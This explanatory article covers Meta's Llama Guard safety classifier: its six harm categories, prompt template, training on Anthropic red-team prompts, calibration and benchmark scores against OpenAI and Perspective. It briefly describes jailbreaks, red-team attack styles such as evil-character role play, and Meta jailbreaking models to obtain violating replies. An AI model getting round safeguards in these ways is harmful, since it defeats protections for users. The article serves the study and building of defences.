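# Llama Guard (2023): how Meta's safety classifier was built, what it counted as harmful, and how it scored

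## What is Llama Guard, and what does it count as unsafe?

Llama Guard is an AI model that checks conversations between people and chatbots for harmful content. Meta, which develops the Llama language models, released it in December 2023. It labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply "safe" or "unsafe", and if the label is "unsafe", it also lists the kinds of harm involved. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model was built and how it scored against existing moderation services.

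A model with this job is called a safeguard model. It is separate from the chatbot it protects, and developers can use it to check the user's message (the prompt), the chatbot's reply (the response), or both. If the prompt is unsafe, the application can reject it without running the chatbot, which saves computation. If the response is unsafe, the application sends the user a refusal instead. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) explains that the second check can catch what the first one missed because the response provides extra evidence. The same safeguard model can pass a prompt as harmless, then correctly flag it when given the response too. Llama Guard judges whole messages, but some safeguard models can also check a response while the chatbot is writing it, giving a new verdict after every token (a word or piece of a word). *SalamahBench* (2026) covers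 both ways of checking a response.

Companies also train chatbots themselves to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the training, so companies add filters as an extra layer. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers. It counts input and output filters among the primary safeguards against misuse of deployed AI and cites Llama Guard as the "canonical first-generation example" of a model trained specially to filter.

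Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2-7B, a general language model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Llama 2-7B had already learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, which shifts its parameters towards that task. For Llama Guard, each example paired a message with the correct verdict. When Inan and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B a classification task without fine-tuning and with no examples in the prompt, it produced only malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

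Meta announced Llama Guard on 7 December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, an umbrella project for open safety tools whose first release also included cybersecurity tests. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta promised permissive licences for research and commercial use, and advised developers to check all of a language model's inputs and outputs against content guidelines suited to their application.

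### The complaints about existing moderation services

Developers could already send text to a moderation service in 2023. The best known were the Perspective API, which Google's unit Jigsaw built for online comments, the OpenAI Moderation API, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. A developer's program sends text to one of these APIs over the internet and receives scores, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Inan and colleagues had four complaints about using these services to guard a chatbot.

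According to the Llama Guard paper, no available moderation tool separated the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the chatbot. Users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it, so a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one, which counts as criminal planning.

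They also objected that each service enforces a fixed policy. The provider chooses the categories and draws the lines, and a developer with different needs cannot redraw them. The reason lies in how such classifiers learn. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the policy from the labels. The text of the policy never enters the model, so a new policy means new training. (Llama Guard takes its categories as part of its input.)

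The remaining complaints concern the models themselves. Developers could reach them only through an API, so they could not fine-tune them for their own use. The models were also small, and less capable than the large language models they were supposed to monitor. The complaint about size was fair to OpenAI's service at the time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the service's classifier as a "lightweight" model, built from a pretrained GPT model with eight small output units added, one for each category.

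Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI moved its service to a model based on GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), so the complaint about small models no longer has much force for that service. OpenAI now also returns separate scores for the prompt and the response, but it uses the same model and categories for both, whereas Inan and colleagues wanted asking and answering treated as different tasks. The Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

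The complaint about fixed policies has held up best. OpenAI's service still uses a fixed list of categories, now thirteen, but in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of downloadable models that apply whatever policy the developer supplies when running them. Classifiers trained for a fixed policy still have advantages. OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still judge content better than its new models, and they are faster and cheaper to run.

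### The six categories

A safety classifier needs a list of harm categories, called a taxonomy, and guidelines for what is and is not allowed in each category. Llama Guard's taxonomy has six categories, and its guidelines exist in two versions. Inan and colleagues defined each category in a few sentences. Meta also published the prompt text that developers feed to the model, which lists what a chatbot "should not" do and what it "can" do under each category. The table draws the prohibitions from both versions and the permissions from the prompt text.

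| Category | Forbidden | Permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence and Hate | Encouraging violence or helping people plan it; slurs, hateful statements and support for discrimination over characteristics such as race, religion, gender or disability | Information about violence and discrimination; discussion of hate and of violent events in history |
| Sexual Content | Erotic conversation; encouraging someone, who could be underage, to engage in sex acts | Sex education, general information about sexual activity, guidance on sexual health |
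| Guns and Illegal Weapons | Encouraging or helping with crimes that involve getting, making or using guns, explosives, or chemical or biological weapons | Discussion of firearms and of the arguments for and against owning them |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Encouraging or helping people to make, traffic or use illegal drugs, tobacco, alcohol or cannabis | What the substances contain and do; how manufacturers make them, short of step-by-step instructions |
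| Suicide and Self-Harm | Encouraging, condoning or romanticising self-harm; information on methods | General information, such as statistics and the mental health problems involved |
| Criminal Planning | Encouraging or helping with crimes such as theft, arson, kidnapping or financial crime | How criminals commit crimes, short of a roadmap; how crime prevention works, short of how to defeat it |

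These rules generally allow discussion of dangerous subjects but not usable help. The difference is often the level of detail. A chatbot may explain how burglars choose houses, but not in enough detail to serve as a plan. Stated intent also matters. For crimes and weapons, the prompt text specifically mentions cases in which the person indicates that they may act on the information, so two people could make the same request and get different verdicts because one of them mentioned a plan to act on it.

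The two versions of the guidelines differ slightly. On substances, Inan and colleagues cover only encouraging or helping people to produce, transfer or consume them illegally. The prompt text forbids encouraging people to use regulated substances, including tobacco and alcohol, and specifies illegal conduct only for production. Read literally, the prompt text would bar a chatbot from recommending a wine with dinner, while the paper's definition would allow it. On weapons, the paper's definition is broader. It expressly covers instructions for making explosives or chemical weapons, while the prompt text mentions only planning, committing and encouraging weapons crimes.

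The prompt text is also loose about whose behaviour it covers. Its lists are rules for a chatbot, but Meta's template uses the same lists when Llama Guard judges the user. A user who asks how to make a drug has not helped anyone make it. Labelling that prompt "unsafe" requires assuming that a request for forbidden help is itself a violation, which the lists don't state.

### Two unusual rules

Inan and colleagues apply the Criminal Planning category only to content that could not fall under any of the other five. A message that encourages violence belongs under Violence and Hate, even though most violence is also a crime. Without this rule, much of what the guidelines forbid on weapons and drugs would also be labelled Criminal Planning because it is illegal. The boundary with Violence and Hate is still unclear, since the paper's examples of Criminal Planning include arson and kidnapping,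 which many people would call violent. The published prompt text also omits the rule, so a model given only that text could only have learned it from the labelled examples in its training.

The self-harm rule is the strictest in the guidelines. When a person expresses or implies an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues count any response as a violation unless it links to appropriate health resources, even if it is "entirely supportive". For example, if a user writes that they do not want to be alive any more, a chatbot's reply offering sympathy and a chance to keep talking would be unsafe under the guidelines unless it also included a link to a resource such as a crisis line.

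The self-harm category contains the only rule in the guidelines that a reply can break by leaving something out. If the user's message expresses or implies an intent to self-harm, a reply that omits information about health resources is a violation, even if everything it does say is harmless. Accordingly, self-harm is the only category in the prompt text with a third list, headed "should", which instructs the chatbot to provide this information. A safeguard model therefore cannot apply the rule to a reply without also seeing the user's message.

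Neither version makes clear whether the user's message is unsafe. On a plain reading, a confession of suicidal thoughts does not count as unsafe, because it does not encourage, condone or enable self-harm. OpenAI has a separate category for messages in which users express an intent to harm themselves, so an application can respond to them differently from people who promote suicide.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

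Inan and colleagues called their list of six categories a sample taxonomy. No standard list existed, so they assembled one from risks that developers commonly consider, and they did not intend it to cover every risk. Meta wrote in the model card, the description it published with the model, that the taxonomy "does not necessarily reflect Meta's own internal policies" and is there to demonstrate the method.

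OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, described by Markov and colleagues, had separate categories for harassment, sexual content involving minors, and extremely graphic violence. Llama Guard has no specific guidance on any of the three, as Inan and colleagues acknowledged. Its taxonomy mentions minors only in a remark that the person whom a sexual message encourages "could be underage", so the model gives the same label to erotic fiction about adults and to the sexual abuse of a child. Its rule against hateful statements protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race or religion. OpenAI's documentation classifies abuse aimed at chess players as harassment because chess players are not a protected group. Under Llama Guard's six categories, the same abuse would be safe unless it encouraged violence.

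Llama Guard also merges categories that other taxonomies separate, especially violence and hate. *AEGIS* (2024), which presents a later safety taxonomy, acknowledges that broad categories may be easier for a model to predict, but argues that customers need finer distinctions. For example, a platform that wants to report child abuse material to the authorities but only hide erotica would need separate labels for them.

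Meta later filled some of these gaps, which suggests that it came to see them as real. The eleven categories in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* include child exploitation, sex crimes, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), and they separate hate from violent crime. Llama Guard 3's fourteen categories, listed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, add defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse. General harassment still has no separate category.

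### How to score a classifier

Before Llama Guard gives a verdict, it computes a score, which is the probability that its first word will be "unsafe". The developer picks a threshold and treats every message that scores above it as unsafe. Any threshold can lead to both false alarms and misses, which the usual measures count separately.

Take 100 messages, of which 10 are unsafe. The classifier flags 12, and 8 of those 12 really are unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. So there are four false alarms and two misses. F1 combines the two measures into their harmonic mean:

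F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 94% in this example, but a classifier that never flags anything would reach 90%. Accuracy is even more misleading on real traffic, where less of the content is unsafe. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, almost 97% of it was safe.

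Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the threshold. With the same 100 messages, a stricter and a looser setting might give these results:

| Threshold | Flagged | Unsafe among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 6 | 5 | 83% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Low | 30 | 10 | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |

Which row is best depends on the use. The low threshold and its twenty false alarms might be acceptable in a children's homework helper, but probably not in a tool for crime novelists. To compare classifiers without first choosing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall for every possible threshold and measure the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. A perfect classifier scores 1. A common way to compute the AUPRC is to rank all messages from the highest score to the lowest, calculate the precision up to and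 including each truly unsafe message, and average these values. If a dataset holds three unsafe messages and they rank first, second and fifth, the values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87.

The AUPRC a classifier would get by chance depends on the share of unsafe items in the dataset. Suppose a classifier scores the 100 messages at random. However many it flags, about 10% of them will be unsafe, because 10% of all the messages are. Precision therefore stays near 0.10 at every level of recall, so the curve is a flat line at that height and the area under it is 0.10. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the general formula, P / (P + N), where P is the number of positive (here unsafe) items and N is the number of negative ones. Random scoring gets 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and 0.09 when there is one unsafe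 item for every ten safe ones. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore poor on a dataset that is half unsafe but strong on one where unsafe messages are rare. AUPRC can be used to compare two classifiers on the same dataset, but comparing one classifier's scores on two datasets tells us little unless we know the share of unsafe items in each.

Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC partly because they thought it highlights performance on the unsafe class. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) calls this common justification unfounded. It argues that AUPRC gives extra weight to performance at thresholds where a classifier flags few items, not to the positive (here, unsafe) class as such. A high AUPRC is therefore evidence mainly that the messages with the highest scores are unsafe. To find out how many unsafe messages the classifier will miss, a developer still has to pick a threshold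 and measure recall there.

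## How does Llama Guard work, and what was it trained on?

Like other language models, Llama Guard takes in text and produces text. Inan and colleagues turned classification into an instruction-following task: the input contains a written instruction and the conversation to check, and the model answers in a fixed format. They call this input the "Llama Guard prompt", to distinguish it from the prompt that a user sends to the chatbot. It has four parts, which come in this order in Meta's template:

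1. The type of classification. The opening sentence asks the model to check for unsafe content in the messages of one role, either "User" or "Agent" (the template's word for the chatbot).
2. The guidelines. In Meta's version the six categories have the codes O1 to O6.
3. The conversation. It can be a single message, a message and its reply, or a longer exchange.
4. The output format. The closing instruction asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas.

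The model is supposed to judge by the listed categories alone, so a developer can change the policy by editing the list, without retraining.

### Judging the user or the chatbot

The role appears twice in the template, in the opening sentence and in the closing instruction. If a developer changes "User" to "Agent" in both places, the model checks the response instead of the prompt, using the same guidelines. Inan and colleagues therefore didn't need to train a separate model for each task.

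Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave out the chatbot's reply when they check the user's message. When they check the reply, the template includes both the message and the reply.

In the tiger example, the developer first sets the role in the template to "User" and includes only the question, "How do you buy a tiger in America?" The correct output is "safe". The developer then changes the role to "Agent" and adds the chatbot's reply, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct output is now "unsafe", with "O3" on the next line because Criminal Planning is third on the list.

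Llama Guard does not fully separate judging prompts from judging replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every reply with a single space, and had Llama Guard judge the reply. A blank reply should be safe (except after a message about self-harm, where the guidelines require health resources). Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% after safe prompts but only 29% after unsafe ones, so it was partly judging the prompt even when instructed to judge the reply. The gaps were even wider for Llama Guard 2 and 3. Blank replies are an unusual input, and the effect may be smaller with real text, but it could lead Llama Guard to flag a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request.

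The template is also vague about longer conversations, because it refers to "User" or "Agent" messages without specifying the latest one. A Llama Guard 2 prompt that celmore25 posted in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* removes the ambiguity by limiting the question to the last user message.

### From a word to a score

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. For Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the first output token contains the whole verdict and the score can be computed from that token alone. A developer who needs only the score can stop generating there. The model generates the category codes afterwards, with its "unsafe" verdict already in the text.

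Liu and colleagues calculate the score from the logits of the two words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

For example, if u = 4 and s = 2, the score is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or about 0.88. If the model always produces the more probable word, using that word as the classification is the same as applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score.

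Meta's model card says that Meta turns the probability of the first token into an "unsafe" probability, but gives no formula. Users on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, asked how to do this. In *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat*, one of them, jaimebellver, was trying to reproduce a result from the paper and had settled on the same two-word calculation as Liu and colleagues.

Meta's later model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, is more confusing because it says to use the first token's probability as the "unsafe" probability, which works only if the first token is "unsafe". A user who replied to ctdfuji in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard* posted an example in which someone asks how to kill a process in Linux. The first token was "safe", with a probability of 0.9998, so following the card literally would give the message a 0.9998 probability of being unsafe. A Meta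 employee who answered celmore25's question about Llama Guard 2 defined the score more clearly as the probability of the token "unsafe". That should be almost the same as the result of the two-word formula, provided the model gives nearly all its probability to "safe" and "unsafe".

The score is a poor estimate of the probability of harm. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues grouped Llama Guard's verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap, weighted by group size, was 28.5 percentage points over seven sets of prompts and 22.7 over four sets of responses. They consider a gap above 10 points poor. Llama Guard was usually overconfident. On one set of prompts, most of its verdicts had a confidence above 90%.

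A single word can also change the score a lot. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the user's message was only a space, but 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe".

Poor calibration does not affect AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a developer choosing a threshold cannot assume that a message with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being harmful. It is safer to try several thresholds on labelled messages from the application itself.

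### Testing one category at a time

When the input lists all six categories, the first token gives one score for harm of any kind. To get a score for weapons alone, a developer runs the model with only Guns and Illegal Weapons listed and reads the first token of that output. Getting a separate score for each of the six categories takes six runs.

Inan and colleagues used this method, called 1-vs-all, to measure Llama Guard's performance on each category. In the weapons test, only weapons violations count as unsafe, so the model has to answer "safe" to erotic stories, plans for a burglary and other harmful messages that break no rule on the list. A model that had only learned to recognise harmful text would fail, so Inan and colleagues had to train Llama Guard to answer this way.

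### Where the training examples came from

The prompts came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make chatbots say harmful things in conversation. Deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. The workers produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and Anthropic used these choices to train models to be less harmful.

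Inan and colleagues kept only the first human message of each conversation they used. They then used an internal version of Llama to generate new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. According to the model card, Meta used jailbreaking techniques to get replies that broke the rules, a detail that isn't in the paper.

Meta's in-house red team gave each pair of prompt and response four labels: whether the prompt was safe, its category, and the same two for the response. They also threw out badly formatted examples, which left 13,997 pairs, all in English. Inan and colleagues split these at random, using three quarters for training and one quarter as Meta's test set.

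| Label | Prompts | Share of prompts | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 7,228 | 51.6% | 6,550 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 28.0% | 4,292 |
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 12.5% | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 4.0% | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 2.0% | 347 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 1.2% | 222 |
| Suicide and Self-Harm | 89 | 0.6% | 96 |

All the prompts come from attempts to attack a chatbot, but more than half are safe. Many attacks took several turns, and the opening message may often have been innocent. The share of unsafe messages is still far higher than in the ordinary traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled.

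The unsafe categories vary widely in size, with 44 times as many prompts for Criminal Planning as for self-harm. A random split would leave only about 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing. It would also leave about 72 unsafe replies for training the model on the self-harm category, including its rule about health resources.

The source data partly explains this mix. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks by topic, and self-harm was among the less common tags. But the most common were discrimination, hate speech and violence, while Meta's data has more than twice as many examples of Criminal Planning as of Violence and Hate. Some difference is to be expected, because the two lists define their topics differently and the reviewers tagged whole conversations. The selection may also have changed the mix, but Inan and colleagues do not explain how they got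 from Anthropic's much larger collection to their 13,997 pairs.

Each column of the table adds up to 13,997, so every prompt and every response seems to have just one label. The output format allows Llama Guard to list several categories, but its training data apparently had no examples of this.

There are also 678 more unsafe responses than unsafe prompts, so at least 678 pairs must combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response, as in the tiger example. The model learns from these pairs to judge the response separately from the prompt. The paper does not say how many pairs have an unsafe prompt and a safe response. If there were few, the model could often classify a response correctly by relying on the prompt, which might explain why Liu and colleagues found it doing so.

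### Limits of the data

The crowdworkers' attacks are less varied than one might expect from their number. About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of them, and some workers reused templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues also found no attacks that asked for malicious code, and they knew of successful methods missing from the data, such as asking the chatbot to play an evil character. Llama Guard's training prompts have the same gaps, unless Meta filled them with its own examples.

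People also disagree about what counts as harmful. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers whether an attack had succeeded, agreement was poor to fair, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.32 and 0.55 depending on the method (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Meta's annotators had written guidelines and probably agreed more often. Inan and colleagues express confidence in the labels but report no measure of agreement.

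The replies in Llama Guard's training data all came from Llama models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this makes it less reliable on other chatbots. They tested it on ten chatbots' replies to jailbreak prompts. In line with their suspicion, its calibration was best on Llama 2, where its confidence and accuracy differed by 10.5 points on average, and worst on Solar, where they differed by 49.4. But its F1 was lowest on Llama 2, at 44%, and highest on Koala, at 75%. Most of the other safeguard models in the test also had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, including some trained on replies from many chatbots. Llama 2's replies may have been harder to classify, or may have included too few unsafe ones for a stable F1.

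### How Meta trained the model

Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 models because it is the cheapest to run. They trained it on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. The batch size was 2, meaning the model processed two sequences before each update of its parameters. Each sequence could be up to 4,096 tokens long, which leaves room for both the guidelines and the conversation. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 2 × 10⁻⁶. Training stopped after 500 updates, which was about one pass through the training data, according to the paper.

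If every training example had contained the same six categories, the list would have carried no information about the right answer, so the model could have ignored the guidelines. Inan and colleagues therefore altered the lists in three ways, a technique called data augmentation. The table applies each alteration to the reply about stealing a tiger.

| Guidelines in the input | Correct output |
| --- | --- |
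| All six categories, in Meta's order | unsafe, O3 |
| Weapons, substances and self-harm removed | unsafe, O3 |
| Criminal Planning removed | safe |
| Criminal Planning swapped with the first category | unsafe, O1 |

In the second row, a random number of categories the example does not violate are removed. The answer stays the same, which teaches the model that irrelevant categories should not affect the verdict.

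The third row is the most important. In it, every category the example violates is removed from the list, and the label changes to "safe". The same text can now be safe or unsafe depending on the list, so the model has to use the list to get the answer right, and the 1-vs-all tests depend on it doing so.

The last change shuffles the category numbers and updates the expected codes to match. Otherwise the model could memorise that theft is always O3 and would give the wrong code to any developer who put the categories in a different order.

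Relabelling can cause a problem when a message could violate two categories. Suppose a user asks for help with a murder, and the annotators label the request "Violence and Hate". If that category is removed from the prompt, the label becomes "safe", even though Criminal Planning may still be listed and its text forbids help with crimes. The "safe" label follows the paper's rule that Criminal Planning is a last resort, but the prompt omits that rule, so the model would be learning to contradict the guidelines in its prompt.

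All three alterations change which categories appear or how they are numbered. Inan and colleagues describe none that rewrites the rules within a category or adds a new category. Training therefore covered deleting a category such as Sexual Content, but a developer who decides to permit slurs in quotations or forbid talk of politics is relying on the model to generalise. The Meta employee who answered celmore25 warned that even Llama Guard 2, which had extra training for adaptability, could perform poorly on categories unlike the usual ones in content moderation.

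### Where Meta's accounts differ

Meta's documents describe the original training data in three different ways. According to the paper, all the prompts come from Anthropic. The Llama Guard model card adds red-teaming examples that Meta collected itself, but does not say how many. The Llama Guard 3 card says that the replies came from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta did not release Llama 3 until April 2024, four months after Llama Guard, so either the replies came from an early internal version of Llama 3 or the card describes data that Meta extended after releasing Llama Guard. That card also cites a different Anthropic paper as the source of the prompts than the Llama Guard paper does.

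The size of the training set is also uncertain. The model card mentions about 13,000 training examples, but the training share of the 13,997 examples, three quarters, is only about 10,500. Meta may have used the larger number loosely for the whole dataset, including the test set, or the in-house examples may account for the extra 2,500.

The training length is also hard to reconcile with the data. The following figures are inferred. If the batch size of 2 applies to each GPU, eight GPUs would process 16 sequences per step, or 8,000 in 500 steps. That is about 76% of an epoch of 10,500 examples. If each pair served as two examples, one for judging the prompt and one for judging the response, it would be only 38% of an epoch. If the batch size of 2 was the total for all eight GPUs, training would have covered only 1,000 sequences.

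Several ordinary training practices could explain the gap. Meta may have packed more than one example into each sequence, or combined several batches before each update. The count is also uncertain because Meta did not specify in the paper whether the augmented examples replaced the originals or were added to them. Meta has not released the annotated data, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

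## How did it score against OpenAI, Perspective, Azure and GPT-4?

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with other classifiers on Meta's test set and two public datasets, the OpenAI moderation dataset and ToxicChat. They call a test on-policy if its labels follow the classifier's own taxonomy, and off-policy if they follow someone else's. Meta's test set is on-policy for Llama Guard and off-policy for the other classifiers. OpenAI's classifier has the advantage on the OpenAI moderation dataset. ToxicChat's labels follow neither company's taxonomy.

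### The two public datasets

OpenAI published its moderation dataset in 2022 with the paper by Markov and colleagues. Its 1,680 texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. Each text has a yes-or-no label for each of eight harm categories and counts as unsafe if at least one label is "yes". Liu and colleagues count 522 unsafe texts, or 31%. The dataset is an odd test for a chatbot filter because, as *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper on Google's safeguard models, notes, the texts resemble neither users' prompts nor a model's output. *ShieldGemma* treats them as output, while Inan and colleagues treated them as prompts.

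*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to Llama Guard's intended use. It contains 10,166 messages that people sent to an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages, counting offensive, sexist and hateful language and some other undesired content as toxic. They write that at least three annotators had to agree on a label, but also that only two saw each message and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled about 7.1% of the messages toxic.

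To save labelling work, Lin and colleagues ran the Perspective API on the first 7,599 messages in the dataset and marked the 4,668 that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial on 720 hand-labelled messages, they estimated that this cutoff would miss one toxic message in 48. They later labelled another 2,756 messages by hand. According to their announcement, 5,634 messages in the final dataset have human labels.

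Lin and colleagues tested classifiers only on messages with human labels. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) did the same, using the 2,853 such messages in the test half, of which 362 (13%) are toxic or attempt a jailbreak. Inan and colleagues do not specify which portion they used. Including the messages that Perspective had filtered out would have favoured Perspective. Those messages are at the bottom of Perspective's ranking, so they hardly affect its AUPRC, but another classifier may have ranked some of them higher and lost precision. Any toxic message that Perspective missed would also be labelled safe, so flagging it would count as a false alarm.

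### Scores on the three datasets

For these tests, Inan and colleagues used Llama Guard zero-shot, with the dataset's categories and a short description of them in the prompt but no examples. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC. The last row is the chance level, inferred from the share of unsafe items. For Meta's test set, that share comes from the whole annotated dataset, because the paper gives no separate counts for the test quarter.

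| Classifier | Meta's prompts | Meta's responses | OpenAI moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| Chance level | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.07 (all messages) or 0.13 (human-labelled only) |

Llama Guard scored well above the other tools on Meta's data, slightly above them on ToxicChat, and slightly below OpenAI on OpenAI's own dataset.

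Perspective's score falls from 0.728 on Meta's prompts to 0.532 on ToxicChat, but the chance level is also lower on ToxicChat. On both datasets, Perspective covers about half of the distance between chance and a perfect score, and the same is roughly true of OpenAI. Llama Guard covers 89% of that distance on Meta's prompts but only about 60% on ToxicChat. This is a crude comparison, but it suggests that Llama Guard's performance dropped much more than the other two's on data from elsewhere.

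Inan and colleagues give no error bars. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUPRC is √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the score and n is the number of unsafe items. For Llama Guard on the OpenAI moderation dataset, this gives √(0.847 × 0.153/522), or about 0.016. OpenAI's lead of 0.009 is smaller than that, so the two classifiers are effectively tied. On ToxicChat, the standard error is about 0.018 if Meta scored all the messages and 0.025 if it scored only half, so Llama Guard's lead of 0.038 over OpenAI could also be partly luck. On Meta's prompts, the standard error is about 0.006, so chance cannot explain Llama Guard's lead of 0.181.

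Nobody will be able to rerun the Perspective tests once the service closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that uses such services for measurement.

### Comparing classifiers with different categories

The OpenAI and Perspective APIs return a separate score for each of their own categories. To get one overall score for a message, Inan and colleagues took the highest:

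overall score = max(score for category 1, score for category 2, …)

The comparison used each API's highest category score as its overall score, whether or not the category was the right one. If an API gives a request for help with a burglary 0.02 for hate and 0.70 for violence, its overall score is 0.70, and it gets credit for detecting an unsafe message even though it misclassified the burglary as violence. Taking the maximum can also hurt an API. Perspective has a category for profanity, which Meta's guidelines do not forbid, so a harmless question with a swear word in it may get a high overall score and count as a false alarm.

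Scores for single categories are harder to compare because Llama Guard and the APIs were tested differently. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard with the 1-vs-all method, which counts messages that violate other categories as safe. They could not tell an API with fixed categories to look for only one kind of harm, so they tested the APIs with a method called 1-vs-benign, which drops those messages. In the weapons test, for example, Llama Guard has to rank requests for weapons above plans for a burglary, while the APIs only have to rank them above harmless messages. Inan and colleagues warn that this can make the APIs look too good.

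The table shows the AUPRC for each category on Meta's prompts. The chance levels, again inferred from the whole annotated dataset, differ between the two methods because 1-vs-benign leaves fewer messages in the test.

| Category | Llama Guard | Chance (1-vs-all) | OpenAI | Perspective | Chance (1-vs-benign) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence and Hate | 0.857 | 0.13 | 0.666 | 0.578 | 0.19 |
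| Sexual Content | 0.692 | 0.02 | 0.231 | 0.243 | 0.04 |
| Criminal Planning | 0.927 | 0.28 | 0.596 | 0.534 | 0.35 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 0.798 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 0.944 | 0.04 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| Suicide and Self-Harm | 0.842 | 0.01 | 0.417 | 0.107 | 0.01 |

Both APIs scored barely above chance on weapons (0.035 and 0.054), mostly because neither had a category for them in 2023. A politely worded request for bomb-making instructions might not match any of their categories. The same effect appears on self-harm, where OpenAI had categories and scored 0.417, while Perspective had none and scored 0.107.

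OpenAI has since filled part of the gap with a category for advice on illicit acts and another for such advice when it involves violence or getting a weapon. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRCs of 0.747 and 0.725 for these categories, respectively, on OpenAI's own test data. The weapons score from 2023 therefore doesn't show how well the current service performs.

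Missing categories probably also explain much of Llama Guard's overall lead on Meta's test set. About 69% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data fall under criminal planning, weapons or substances, and neither API had a category for any of these.

### The home advantage

Llama Guard also did much better in categories that OpenAI did cover, such as sexual content (0.692 against 0.231). Part of the reason may be that the two companies' policies define categories with the same name differently. Llama Guard learned Meta's definitions from the same red team that labelled the test set.

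The test data also closely resembles the training data, because both come from a random split of one dataset. Some crowdworkers reused templates, so the test set may well contain near-copies of training prompts.

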